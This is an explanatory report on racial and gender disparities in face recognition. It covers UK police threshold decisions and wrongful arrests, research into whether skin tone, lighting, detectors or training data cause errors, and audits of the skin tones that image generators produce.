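With no threshold, the system put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a system with no threshold also returns somebody when the right person is not in the database, so the laboratory tried five thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. The table uses the laboratory's rates to show how many of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return at least one wrong person.

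| Person in the search picture | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| Asian | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of false results for Black subjects is over 130 times the rate for white subjects. At 0.7 it is only about four times as high, but the absolute difference grows from 55 extra false results per 1,000 searches to 394. Reporting only the ratio would therefore make the looser threshold look fairer.

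The ratio at 0.8 is also very uncertain. The standard error of the white rate is 0.04 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if a single volunteer's pictures had caused all the white false matches. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people and could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between white subjects and the other two groups.

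At this threshold, Black men had a much lower rate than Black women, and a lower rate than Asian men, whose rate was 5.3%. Skin tone can't easily explain either difference. Age also mattered, since subjects over 41 had very few false matches.

These false matches harm people whose photographs are in the database, rather than the people in the search pictures. If police search for an unknown Black woman who has never been arrested, the system may return a photograph of someone else, usually another Black woman. Police may then contact that second woman.

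The test rates do not apply directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while a security camera frame may be blurred, which lowers the scores of true matches and can change the scores of false ones. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so it contains many more possible lookalikes, and its mix of people is different.

A stricter threshold makes the system miss more true matches, and the miss rate also differs between groups. At 0.9 the system made no false matches in any group, but for every 1,000 subjects who were in the database, it missed 131 Black subjects, 87 white subjects and 21 Asian subjects. For Black men the figure was 170. The Home Office points out that police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and victims want offenders found whatever their race, so a missed match can do harm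 even if it may seem to benefit a suspect.

### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The public learned of this gap more than a year after the police did. For *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

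According to the documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The council acknowledged in its papers that the change had reduced bias by race, age and sex, but complained of "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The fall in leads alone doesn't show how much police lost. Some of the missing leads would have been correct, especially where a poor picture had lowered the score of a true match. Others would have pointed to lookalikes and wasted officers' time. To weigh the change, the forces needed to know how many leads at each threshold had identified the right person. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful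 if users accept racial and gender biases".

A threshold of 0.85 may have been a workable compromise. In the laboratory's test, the software still found 97.4% of the people who were in the database at that threshold, and false results for Black women fell from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches. Police would have needed to repeat the test on pictures like their own, which might need a different threshold.

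The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But in its own summary, the Home Office gave the system's success rate "at the operational setting used by police" as over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the rate is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reaches 99.0% only at 0.8. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

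Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but other public bodies did not know. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, found out only around the time of publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to "luck" rather than design.

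### The Home Office's reply, and what happened in 2026

The Home Office defended the system by saying that no decision rests on the algorithm alone, because a trained operator examines the faces it returns and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. It also said that it had bought a replacement from the company Idemia, that the laboratory had tested this replacement, and that police could use it at settings with no significant demographic variation.

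Human checks help, but they are least reliable where they matter most, because the software picks out the people in a huge database who look most like the suspect. The operator then has to reject the faces that are easiest to mistake for the suspect's.

In February 2026, reporters revealed that police had arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. A retrospective face recognition search had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that he offered proof that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody anyway. One case can't establish a racial pattern, but it does show that the promised checks can fail even when police could verify the suspect's alibi. The Federation of American Scientists'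 *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, and calls such errors "as much human as machine".

The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to examine the safeguards. The inspectorate's findings came out in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of them. Some investigators did not know that a face match was intelligence and not evidence. Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

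According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. Police are therefore very unlikely to have gone back to the threshold at which only 14% of searches returned one. The 74% figure doesn't measure how many of the matches were correct.

The replacement is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to come into operation in 2026, but *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published by the department on 4 November, said that forces could start to introduce it "from next year". It also described the new algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than the department's earlier one that settings exist with no significant variation. Even the old software meets that earlier standard for false matches, since it made none for anyone in the test at a threshold of 0.9.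 The results in practice depend on the threshold that police actually use, and whether they keep it when the number of leads falls.

Cognitec's marketing manager offered a different defence in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. She said that upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The current version was 5.9. The laboratory's report covers only the old version, but if she is right, the police could have reduced the gap by updating software they already had.

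### Live face recognition

Police also use live face recognition on the street, where a camera scans people walking past and the system compares their faces with a watchlist, usually of wanted people. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Watchlists are far smaller than the national database, so each face has fewer lookalikes to match, but a false match affects the passer-by immediately. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, told reporters that police detained him for 30 minutes after a false alert, until he proved who he was.

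Essex Police commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to test its live facial recognition system. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. The system recognised about half of those who were on the watchlist, and it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. It misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the actors. If race made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This suggests that the system misidentifies Black people more often, but six errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

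The force paused its live deployments because of the possible bias. It worked with the supplier to update the software, commissioned further academic assessment and revised its procedures. By March 2026 it said it was confident enough to restart. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had paused before the regulator audited it, and adds that the regulator was still working with the force on the risks.

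The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's Apollo 4 with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. The laboratory also considered a looser threshold of 50, but the summary does not report the same result there. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police use NEC's NeoFace, and an earlier laboratory test also found no significant gap between groups for its live version at some settings.

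The laboratory and street results conflict less than they appear to. According to Wilding and Booth, the laboratory also found that the system recognised Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the collection of volunteers' pictures from its test of the police database, and a test on 401 people can miss a moderate gap. For example, a system that makes no errors on 111 Black volunteers could still fail for up to about 3% of all Black people. Street conditions can also create differences that do not appear in good photographs.

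False alerts are rare in actual use. The Metropolitan Police scanned 3.1 million faces and had 10 false alerts, or one per 310,000 faces, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Officers dismissed four of them without approaching the person. Eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the ethnic mix of everyone scanned. The live system made far fewer errors than the national database search did in its test at a threshold of 0.8, mainly because police run the live system with short watchlists and strict thresholds.

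### Would an accurate system be fair?

Some critics think making face recognition more accurate would not solve the main problem. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the long-held position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not". Police can still use an accurate system to track people, and they may use it mostly on the groups they already stop and arrest most.

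There is some evidence for this from South Wales, where officers can photograph a person with a smartphone and search for the face with NeoFace. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), again drawing on the Guardian, reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested. Yet Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that the laboratory found no demographic variation when police used NeoFace in this way. The imbalance came from the officers' choices, so a better algorithm would not change it. The force scanned only 271 people that year and is reviewing its approach.

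The Essex study raises a harder problem, which reducing false matches would not fix. A live system could misidentify no one and still recognise a larger share of the Black offenders on its watchlist than of the white ones. White offenders would then be more likely to walk past undetected.

The National Physical Laboratory adjusted its results to match the ethnic mix of people arrested in England and Wales. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for in the national database can matter more than the algorithm's bias, but its figures show that the algorithm also matters a great deal. White men accounted for about 69% of the arrests but only 29% of the wrong people whom the system ranked first at a threshold of 0.7. Black women accounted for 1% of arrests and 9% of the wrong people, and Asian men for 7% and 27%.

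The best reply to the objection is that unequal policing and unequal errors add to each other, so removing the errors would still spare many innocent people, most of them from the groups that police already search for disproportionately. Supporters also cite the Home Office, which credits fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months and says that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison area, that fall doesn't show that the cameras reduced crime. The Home Office's planned law would let police use face recognition only where intelligence and proportionality justify it, and would create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using it. These rules would address whom police search for, which accuracy tests can't do.

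Making face recognition more accurate also wouldn't change whose photographs the police hold. Choudhury was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept his photograph, and they took another after the burglary arrest. The inspectors found that forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

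## Is skin tone itself the cause of the errors?

A gap in error rates between two groups with different skin tones doesn't show that skin tone causes it. Black and white volunteers also differ, on average, in face shape, hairstyle and make-up, in how well a camera captures them, and in how many people like them appear in the training data. Sirotin (2021), who helps run face recognition tests for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives height as an example. If a camera takes worse pictures of some people because of their height, their poor results may come from the pictures rather than the matching algorithm.

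Each possible cause predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What testers should find if it explains the gap |
|---|---|
| The software's response to skin colour | Changing only the skin colour in a picture changes the result |
| Image capture | The gap varies with the camera and lighting, and shrinks when every face is well exposed |
| Face shape, hair or make-up | The gap remains after recolouring, and in excellent photographs |
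| Training data | The gap changes when developers train the same model on a different mix of people |

Several causes can operate together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Recolouring real faces

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the role of skin colour in gender classification, the task *Gender Shades* had made famous. They rebuilt that study's collection of parliamentary portraits and ran it through IBM's service, which correctly classified 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

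They then recoloured the faces, changing only brightness because light and dark skin in these portraits differed in almost nothing else. One method added or subtracted a fixed amount of brightness. A slower method, with more realistic results, rearranged the skin's brightness values to match those of a lighter or darker face. With the simple method, lightening gave the right answer for only 5 of 212 dark-skinned women whom the service had previously got wrong; with the realistic method, it did so for 9. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one.

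Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type has a minimal effect. That is slightly too strong. By their count the service had misclassified only 33 of the dark-skinned women, so nine corrections are about a quarter of its mistakes. But even if lightening caused no new mistakes, accuracy would rise only to about 87%, so most of the gap must have another cause. (Most of the researchers worked at IBM and were testing their employer's product.)

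Hair was an obvious possible cause, because 29 of the 33 misclassified women had short hair. The researchers therefore trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One of these correctly classified 97.6% of light-skinned women and 82.5% of dark-skinned women, so the gap remained. The researchers also looked for the smallest part of a picture that was enough for a classifier to label it "female", and mostly found lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. This suggests that the classifier, which was trained on pictures of celebrities, had learned what celebrities look like. The analysis doesn't prove that make-up or face structure caused the errors, and it used a different and less accurate classifier than IBM's.

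### Matched synthetic faces

Recolouring can't easily change someone's hair, so *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used a face generator, which turns a list of numbers into a face. Moving the numbers in a particular direction changes mainly one feature. The researchers found directions for skin tone, hair length and gender, and used them to make eight versions of each of 1,000 faces, one for every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each feature of each picture. The researchers then removed unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, which left 5,335 pictures.

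The researchers trained two gender classifiers and tested them. On real parliamentary portraits, both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, make-up, facial hair and gender all mattered. According to the researchers, few of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so errors on short-haired women looked like errors on dark-skinned women.

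This doesn't fit well with the result from cropped faces, where the gap remained with no hair in view. But the classifiers were different, and without hair in the image, a classifier has to rely on other features, which may also differ between the groups.

The generator was also less precise than the design requires, because it tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women as women, which would hide a real effect of skin tone. The raters didn't record earrings, so the analysis couldn't correct for them.

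*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the method to face matching. The researchers made white, Black and East Asian versions of 100 starting faces, for both genders, and varied the pose, lighting, age and expression. Nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person. Three research models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. The comparison changes face shape along with skin colour, so it can't isolate skin tone, but the errors on East Asian faces are hard to attribute to dark skin.

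### When the camera is part of the test

None of these experiments can reveal a fault in a camera, because lightening a photograph doesn't restore lost detail and no camera photographed the synthetic faces. To test the camera, researchers need to photograph real people whose skin tone they have measured.

In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) had 363 volunteers use 11 commercial face-capture systems. They used a separate, controlled photograph of each person to estimate how much light the person's skin reflected. People with darker skin took longer to use the systems, and their new pictures scored lower when matched against older pictures of themselves. Skin reflectance predicted these differences better than race did. All the pictures went through the same matching algorithm, yet the size of the effect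 varied between capture systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. This is good evidence that the cameras caused much of the effect.

Later tests in the same programme gave consistent results. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports an effect of skin tone in 85 of 158 combinations of camera and matching algorithm. The relationship held among Black volunteers but not among white ones, which suggests that the effect begins only below a certain lightness. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that 9 of 40 combinations in the 2022 test identified at least 95% of people in every skin-tone group, and that the others had trouble taking good photographs. MeriTalk reports that some systems also poorly exposed photographs of people with extremely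 light skin, though less often.

The clearest case comes from *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025), which tested two kiosks intended for processing travellers. The researchers measured the skin of 624 volunteers with a colour meter and sent each person to both machines. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other of 44. After allowing for age, glasses and head coverings, the researchers estimated that the worse kiosk would fail with 8% of people with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% of those with the lightest. Adding race didn't improve the prediction.

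The researchers suspected that the errors came from the software that finds the face in a picture. The worse kiosk used an old detector from OpenCV, a free software library whose Python version people download over half a million times a day. When the researchers ran three detectors on the better kiosk's pictures, the OpenCV detector missed 8.4% of the faces, one from Dlib, another free library, missed 4.0%, and a neural network missed none. The OpenCV detector's estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24% for the darkest. But on controlled portraits of the same people, the same detector missed only 0.32% of faces.

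So skin tone did affect whether the machine worked, but only with an old detector and ordinary pictures. Improving either the detector or the pictures removed nearly all the failures. The study also supports Sirotin's warning about height, since Dlib's estimated failure rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest volunteers to 23% for the tallest.

### Brightness and false matches

To see whether brightness also affects false matches, Wu and colleagues ran their collection of police-style photographs through a commercial algorithm and ArcFace, a widely used research model. They sorted pairs of different people by the brightness of their faces and set each algorithm's threshold so that white men had one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

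False matches were more common when both faces were very dark or very bright. With ArcFace, the false-match rate for Black women was 49% higher when both pictures were dark than when both were of medium brightness. White men's rate more than doubled when both pictures were extremely bright. When the two pictures differed greatly in brightness, the system made fewer false matches but missed more true ones.

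The best results came from faces with brightness between 160 and 205 out of 255. About 60% of the white people's photographs fell in this range, compared with 24% of the Black men's and 28% of the Black women's. Better lighting would therefore help Black people most, but it would not remove the gap, because large differences remained in pairs of medium brightness. The table shows false matches per million comparisons for those pairs.

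| Group | ArcFace | Commercial algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 96 | 96 |
| White women | 359 | 528 |
| Black men | 374 | 34 |
| Black women | 3,273 | 263 |

The medium-brightness category covers 70% of the photographs, so the Black people's faces were probably still darker on average within it. But moving from medium to dark pictures raises the rate by only about half, so brightness can't account for a rate 34 times as high. Brightness also can't explain why the commercial algorithm confused Black men less often than white men, and Black women half as often as white women.

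Poor lighting can also put lighter-skinned people at a disadvantage. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of pictures of the same woman from the same collection. White women's pairs had lower scores than Black women's, which makes misses more likely, and many of the white women's pictures were overexposed. When the researchers selected pairs with similar brightness patterns, the gap between the groups shrank by up to 58%. That figure may overstate the effect of light, because the researchers selected existing pairs and did not relight anyone, and two pictures with similar lighting may also come from the same day, with the same hair and make-up.

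### What skin tone can't explain

If dark skin caused false matches, then even among people of one race, the pairs most likely to be falsely matched should include more dark-skinned people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes a 2020 test of this by Krishnapriya and colleagues, who used photographs of African-American men. They compared pairs of different men whose scores were high enough to cause a false match at a strict threshold with pairs whose scores were average. Three people rated the men's skin on a six-step scale. The mix of skin tones was almost the same in both groups, with both of the algorithms they tried. A second experiment, which used colour-corrected photographs, six raters and an automatic measure of skin tone, gave the same result.

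This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect. A small effect could have been missed, because errors in the ratings would make it harder to detect and the sample included almost nobody with very light skin. The sample also included no women, although Black women often have the highest false match rates.

The result doesn't contradict the camera tests that found an effect of skin tone among Black volunteers, because those tests measured failures to capture or recognise a person. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similarities in facial anatomy. The high false match rates it found for East Asians are also evidence against skin tone as the cause.

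*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) explains how this can happen. Facial measurements such as the width of the nose and the distance between the inner corners of the eyes help to identify people, but some are similar within a demographic group, so an algorithm that relies on them will give higher similarity scores to strangers from the same group. According to Biometric Update's *DHS suggests face biometrics bias reduction method, quantifies demographic effects*, sharing a race and gender accounted for about 10% of the variation in similarity scores, and removing the features associated with race and gender made the algorithm less likely to confuse people from the same group.

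Hair matters more for misses. *Exploring Causes* also describes an experiment in which researchers masked and selected photographs so that men's and women's pictures showed equal amounts of face. Among Black and white people, misses were then as rare for women as for men, or slightly rarer, but false matches were still more common for women.

Another part of the explanation is the use of one threshold for everybody. Researchers often describe how well an algorithm separates pairs of the same person from pairs of different people with a number called d′:

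d′ = |μₛ − μ_d| / √((σₛ² + σ_d²) / 2)

Here μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, for same-person pairs (s) and different-person pairs (d). In Wu and colleagues' medium-brightness pairs, ArcFace had a d′ of 9.9 for Black men and 8.9 for white men, so it separated Black men's faces better. For Black and white women the figures were almost equal, at 8.2 and 8.3. Yet at the shared threshold, Black men had about four times as many false matches as white men, and Black women nine times as many as white women. ArcFace tends to give higher scores to Black pairs of both kinds, so a threshold that is strict for white faces is loose for Black ones. (The measure depends on averages and spread, so it can miss differences in the rare high scores that cause false matches.)

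### Does the training data explain it?

The usual explanation for these gaps is that developers train their models mostly on white faces. The success of Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces supports this, as does the finding in an early study, *Face Recognition Performance*, that training on one racial group improved accuracy for that group. But the study also found that algorithms that did not learn from training data also did worse on women, Black people and young adults, so some of the difference must have come from the photographs, the faces or the design of the algorithms.

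Unequal numbers of training faces do not seem to be the whole problem, since equal numbers did not produce the most equal accuracy in a 2021 study. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues) compared models trained on 89 mixes of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Every mix had 5,000 people and 18 pictures of each, so only the proportions changed. A mix with 30% African faces and 23.3% of each other group gave more equal results than the balanced mix, with the same average accuracy of about 75%. Training only on African faces also gave more equal results than the balanced mix.

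*The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) found more benefit in racial variety. Accuracy differed most between races, on average, when a model had trained on a single race, and least when it had trained on all of them. However, the differences were similar with a balanced dataset and a larger, unbalanced one, and the larger one gave lower error rates for every race. In both studies, the training mix mattered, but equal numbers didn't guarantee equal results. One reason may be that equal numbers of people can still have pictures of different quality and variety. Gwilliam and colleagues found, for instance, that the Asian and Indian faces in their training data filled more of the picture than those in the test data.

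*Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, a study from October 2026, suggests that the right additional data can still help. It tested how well five models recognised children's facial expressions. Accuracy was almost the same for Black and white children, at 60% and 61%, but lower for South Asian children. That doesn't fit an explanation based on dark skin, though the study had only race labels and no skin measurements. The models had originally learned from adults, but adjusting the final part of a model with examples from the children it would be used on removed the errors.

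### Pedestrians in poor light

Pedestrian detection software for self-driving cars is another useful test because it has to work at night. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had people sort pedestrians in road images into lighter and darker Fitzpatrick types. Detectors were less accurate on the darker group. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the gap, so it did not arise simply because darker-skinned people appeared in harder scenes.

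A larger study by Li, Chen and colleagues compared eight detectors and had skin-tone labels for 3,513 pedestrians. Its first version, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), reported a skin-tone gap of about 7.5 percentage points, which grew when brightness or contrast was low. That would fit a combined effect of dark skin and poor light. But skin tone is no longer among the main results in the revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*. Its main finding is that detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

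The evidence that skin tone affects pedestrian detection is weaker than the evidence from the kiosks, because clothes cover most of a pedestrian and raters can't reliably judge the skin tone of a small, dim figure. A better test would be to measure people's skin tone first, then film the same people in the same clothes under different street lighting.

### Choosing a repair

When a system fails to find or recognise darker-skinned people, the first things to fix are the lighting, the exposure and the face detector. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person until their face is in the best brightness range. Replacing an old detector may be even easier, since OpenCV can also run the neural network that missed nobody in the kiosk test. Retraining the matching algorithm on more dark-skinned faces would do little for people whose faces the detector misses.

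If hair or make-up misleads a classifier, adding more dark-skinned women to the training data may help less than adding people with more varied hair and make-up. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend including more long-haired men and short-haired women of every race, as well as more children. If the training mix is at fault, developers should try several mixes and keep the one with the best results for each group, which may not be an equal split.

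False matches are harder to fix. A separate threshold for each group could correct much of the difference in scores, but the system would have to know or guess everyone's race, and it would work badly for people of mixed ancestry. A single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false matches avoids these problems, but the system would miss more true matches. The lasting solution is an algorithm that relies less on features that members of a group share.

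## Which skin tones do image generators produce?

In most published tests since 2023, image generators have produced mostly light-skinned people when given prompts that don't mention skin tone, such as "a doctor". Darker skin appears more often when the prompt mentions poverty or crime. Even a prompt that states a skin tone doesn't reliably produce it.

### How a prompt becomes a face

A text-to-image model first uses a neural network called a text encoder to turn the prompt into lists of numbers. One common encoder, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures to give similar numbers to a picture and to words that describe it. A diffusion model starts with random noise. A second network, guided by the encoded prompt, estimates what noise to remove and repeats this over many steps until a face appears. Different starting noise gives a different face, so testers need many pictures for each prompt.

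Most diffusion models also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt (ε₁) and one without it (ε₀), and combines them:

ε = ε₀ + w(ε₁ − ε₀)

When w is above 1, the result goes past the estimate for the prompt. A higher w gives pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. If most doctors in the training pictures have light skin, a high w can make light-skinned doctors more common in the output than in the training data.

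The training pictures are the most obvious source of a default skin tone. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an early generator that anyone can download, was trained on about 5 billion captioned pictures from the internet, according to *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025). Light skin dominates online pictures of people, as Gleason and colleagues found in image search.

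Even when a collection of photographs is balanced, its captions can teach a model to associate light skin with words that don't mention race. This can happen if people caption a photograph of a Black doctor "a Black doctor" but a photograph of a white doctor just "a doctor". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes evidence of this in CLIP, which tends to match the word "person" with white and male faces, and other faces with words for their race or gender.

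The text encoder carries such associations into the picture. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) describes an experiment in which replacing one letter of a prompt with a lookalike from another script could add cultural features associated with that script. The prompt's meaning had not changed, so the difference must have come from how the model encoded it.

Developers may then tune a model towards pictures that people prefer. Raters who like lighter faces could shift the default towards lighter skin. Even raters with no such preference may not reward variety, because they can't see it when they judge one picture at a time. Wilson and colleagues report that users preferred Stable Diffusion XL's pictures 37% of the time and its predecessor's 7% of the time, yet XL produced a narrower range of skin tones.

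Finally, the prompt that reaches the model may not be the one the user typed. UX Magazine's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* explains that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rewrote each prompt as four new ones, and that the changes included more varied descriptions of people. Before the rewriting, the people it generated were mostly white, young and female. An audit of such a product tests the rewriting and the image model together, so it's hard to tell which of them produced the result.

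### The first audits

Three audits from 2023, all using versions of Stable Diffusion, made these defaults widely known. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan generated pictures of "a person" and compared them with pictures of people of stated genders and nationalities. With version 2.1, the pictures of "a person" most resembled those of men and of people from Europe and North America, according to *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026).

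In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images of workers with US labour statistics and found that the model exaggerated existing racial and gender imbalances. It also associated "a poor person" with dark skin, and prompts that explicitly contradicted a stereotype had limited effect.

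Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, by Nicoletti and Bass, examined 300 pictures for each of 14 prompts and found darker skin in the pictures of lower-paid jobs.

A year later, the Washington Post asked Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney for "a beautiful woman". Wilson and colleagues report that only 9% of the pictures showed dark skin. Newer models have since replaced all the versions tested, but most of the newer models that researchers have examined still default to light skin.

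### Four ways to ask for a person

*Neutral Prompts* (February 2026) tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. It used four prompts, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each model received each prompt 400 times, which produced 3,200 pictures in total.

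An automatic classifier labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. Both percentages are far above the white share of the US population, let alone the world's, so demographics can't justify this default. The classifier labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, while in GPT's it labelled 38 people as Black and six as Asian.

One model defaulted to women and the other to men. The table shows the share of women and the average Monk shade for each prompt. Higher Monk numbers mean darker skin.

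| Prompt | GPT: women | GPT: average shade | Gemini: women | Gemini: average shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 3.50 | 86.5% | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 3.52 | 99.0% | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 3.85 | 89.8% | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 3.42 | 99.5% | 4.49 |

To measure skin tone, the study evened out the contrast in each picture and blended the result equally with the original. It then corrected the white balance using only the background. Software located the skin of the face, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and sorted its pixels into four clusters of similar colour. The study averaged the colour of the largest clusters, which together covered at least 36% of the skin, and matched that average to the nearest shade on each of three scales.

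On a six-colour version of the Fitzpatrick scale, 92% of GPT's faces fell in the two lightest types, compared with 55% of Gemini's. About 15% of Gemini's faces were type IV or darker, but almost none of GPT's were. Gemini therefore produced a wider range of skin tones, but almost entirely among faces that the classifier labelled white.

The colour correction may have made some faces too light. If the background contains nothing white, rescaling its brightest part to white also brightens the face. Two of GPT's results fit this suspicion. Its average of about 3.5 is paler than anyone Cook and colleagues measured. Also, only about four of its 1,600 faces came out as type IV or darker, although 38 people were labelled Black, so either the labels or the colours are wrong for many of those 38. The study checked its correction by eye, but a test on pictures of people with known skin colours would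 have been more convincing. The finding that nearly everyone looked white is more reliable, because a race classifier can also use the shape of the face.

The study found darker skin on women than on men and suggests make-up explains part of the difference. The models often gave women blush and warm contouring, which the software measured as skin. But GPT's averages don't follow that pattern, since the prompt word "someone" produced by far the most women and also the lightest skin.

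### Jobs, places and surnames

People usually ask image generators for something more specific than "someone". *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a University of Virginia study, tested three models with prompts based on 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames. US discrimination law already recognises occupation, place and surname as clues to race. The models were Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs. Each made 15,000 ID-style portraits, 100 per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each person's race, and the team compared the results with US census figures for the same job, place or surname.

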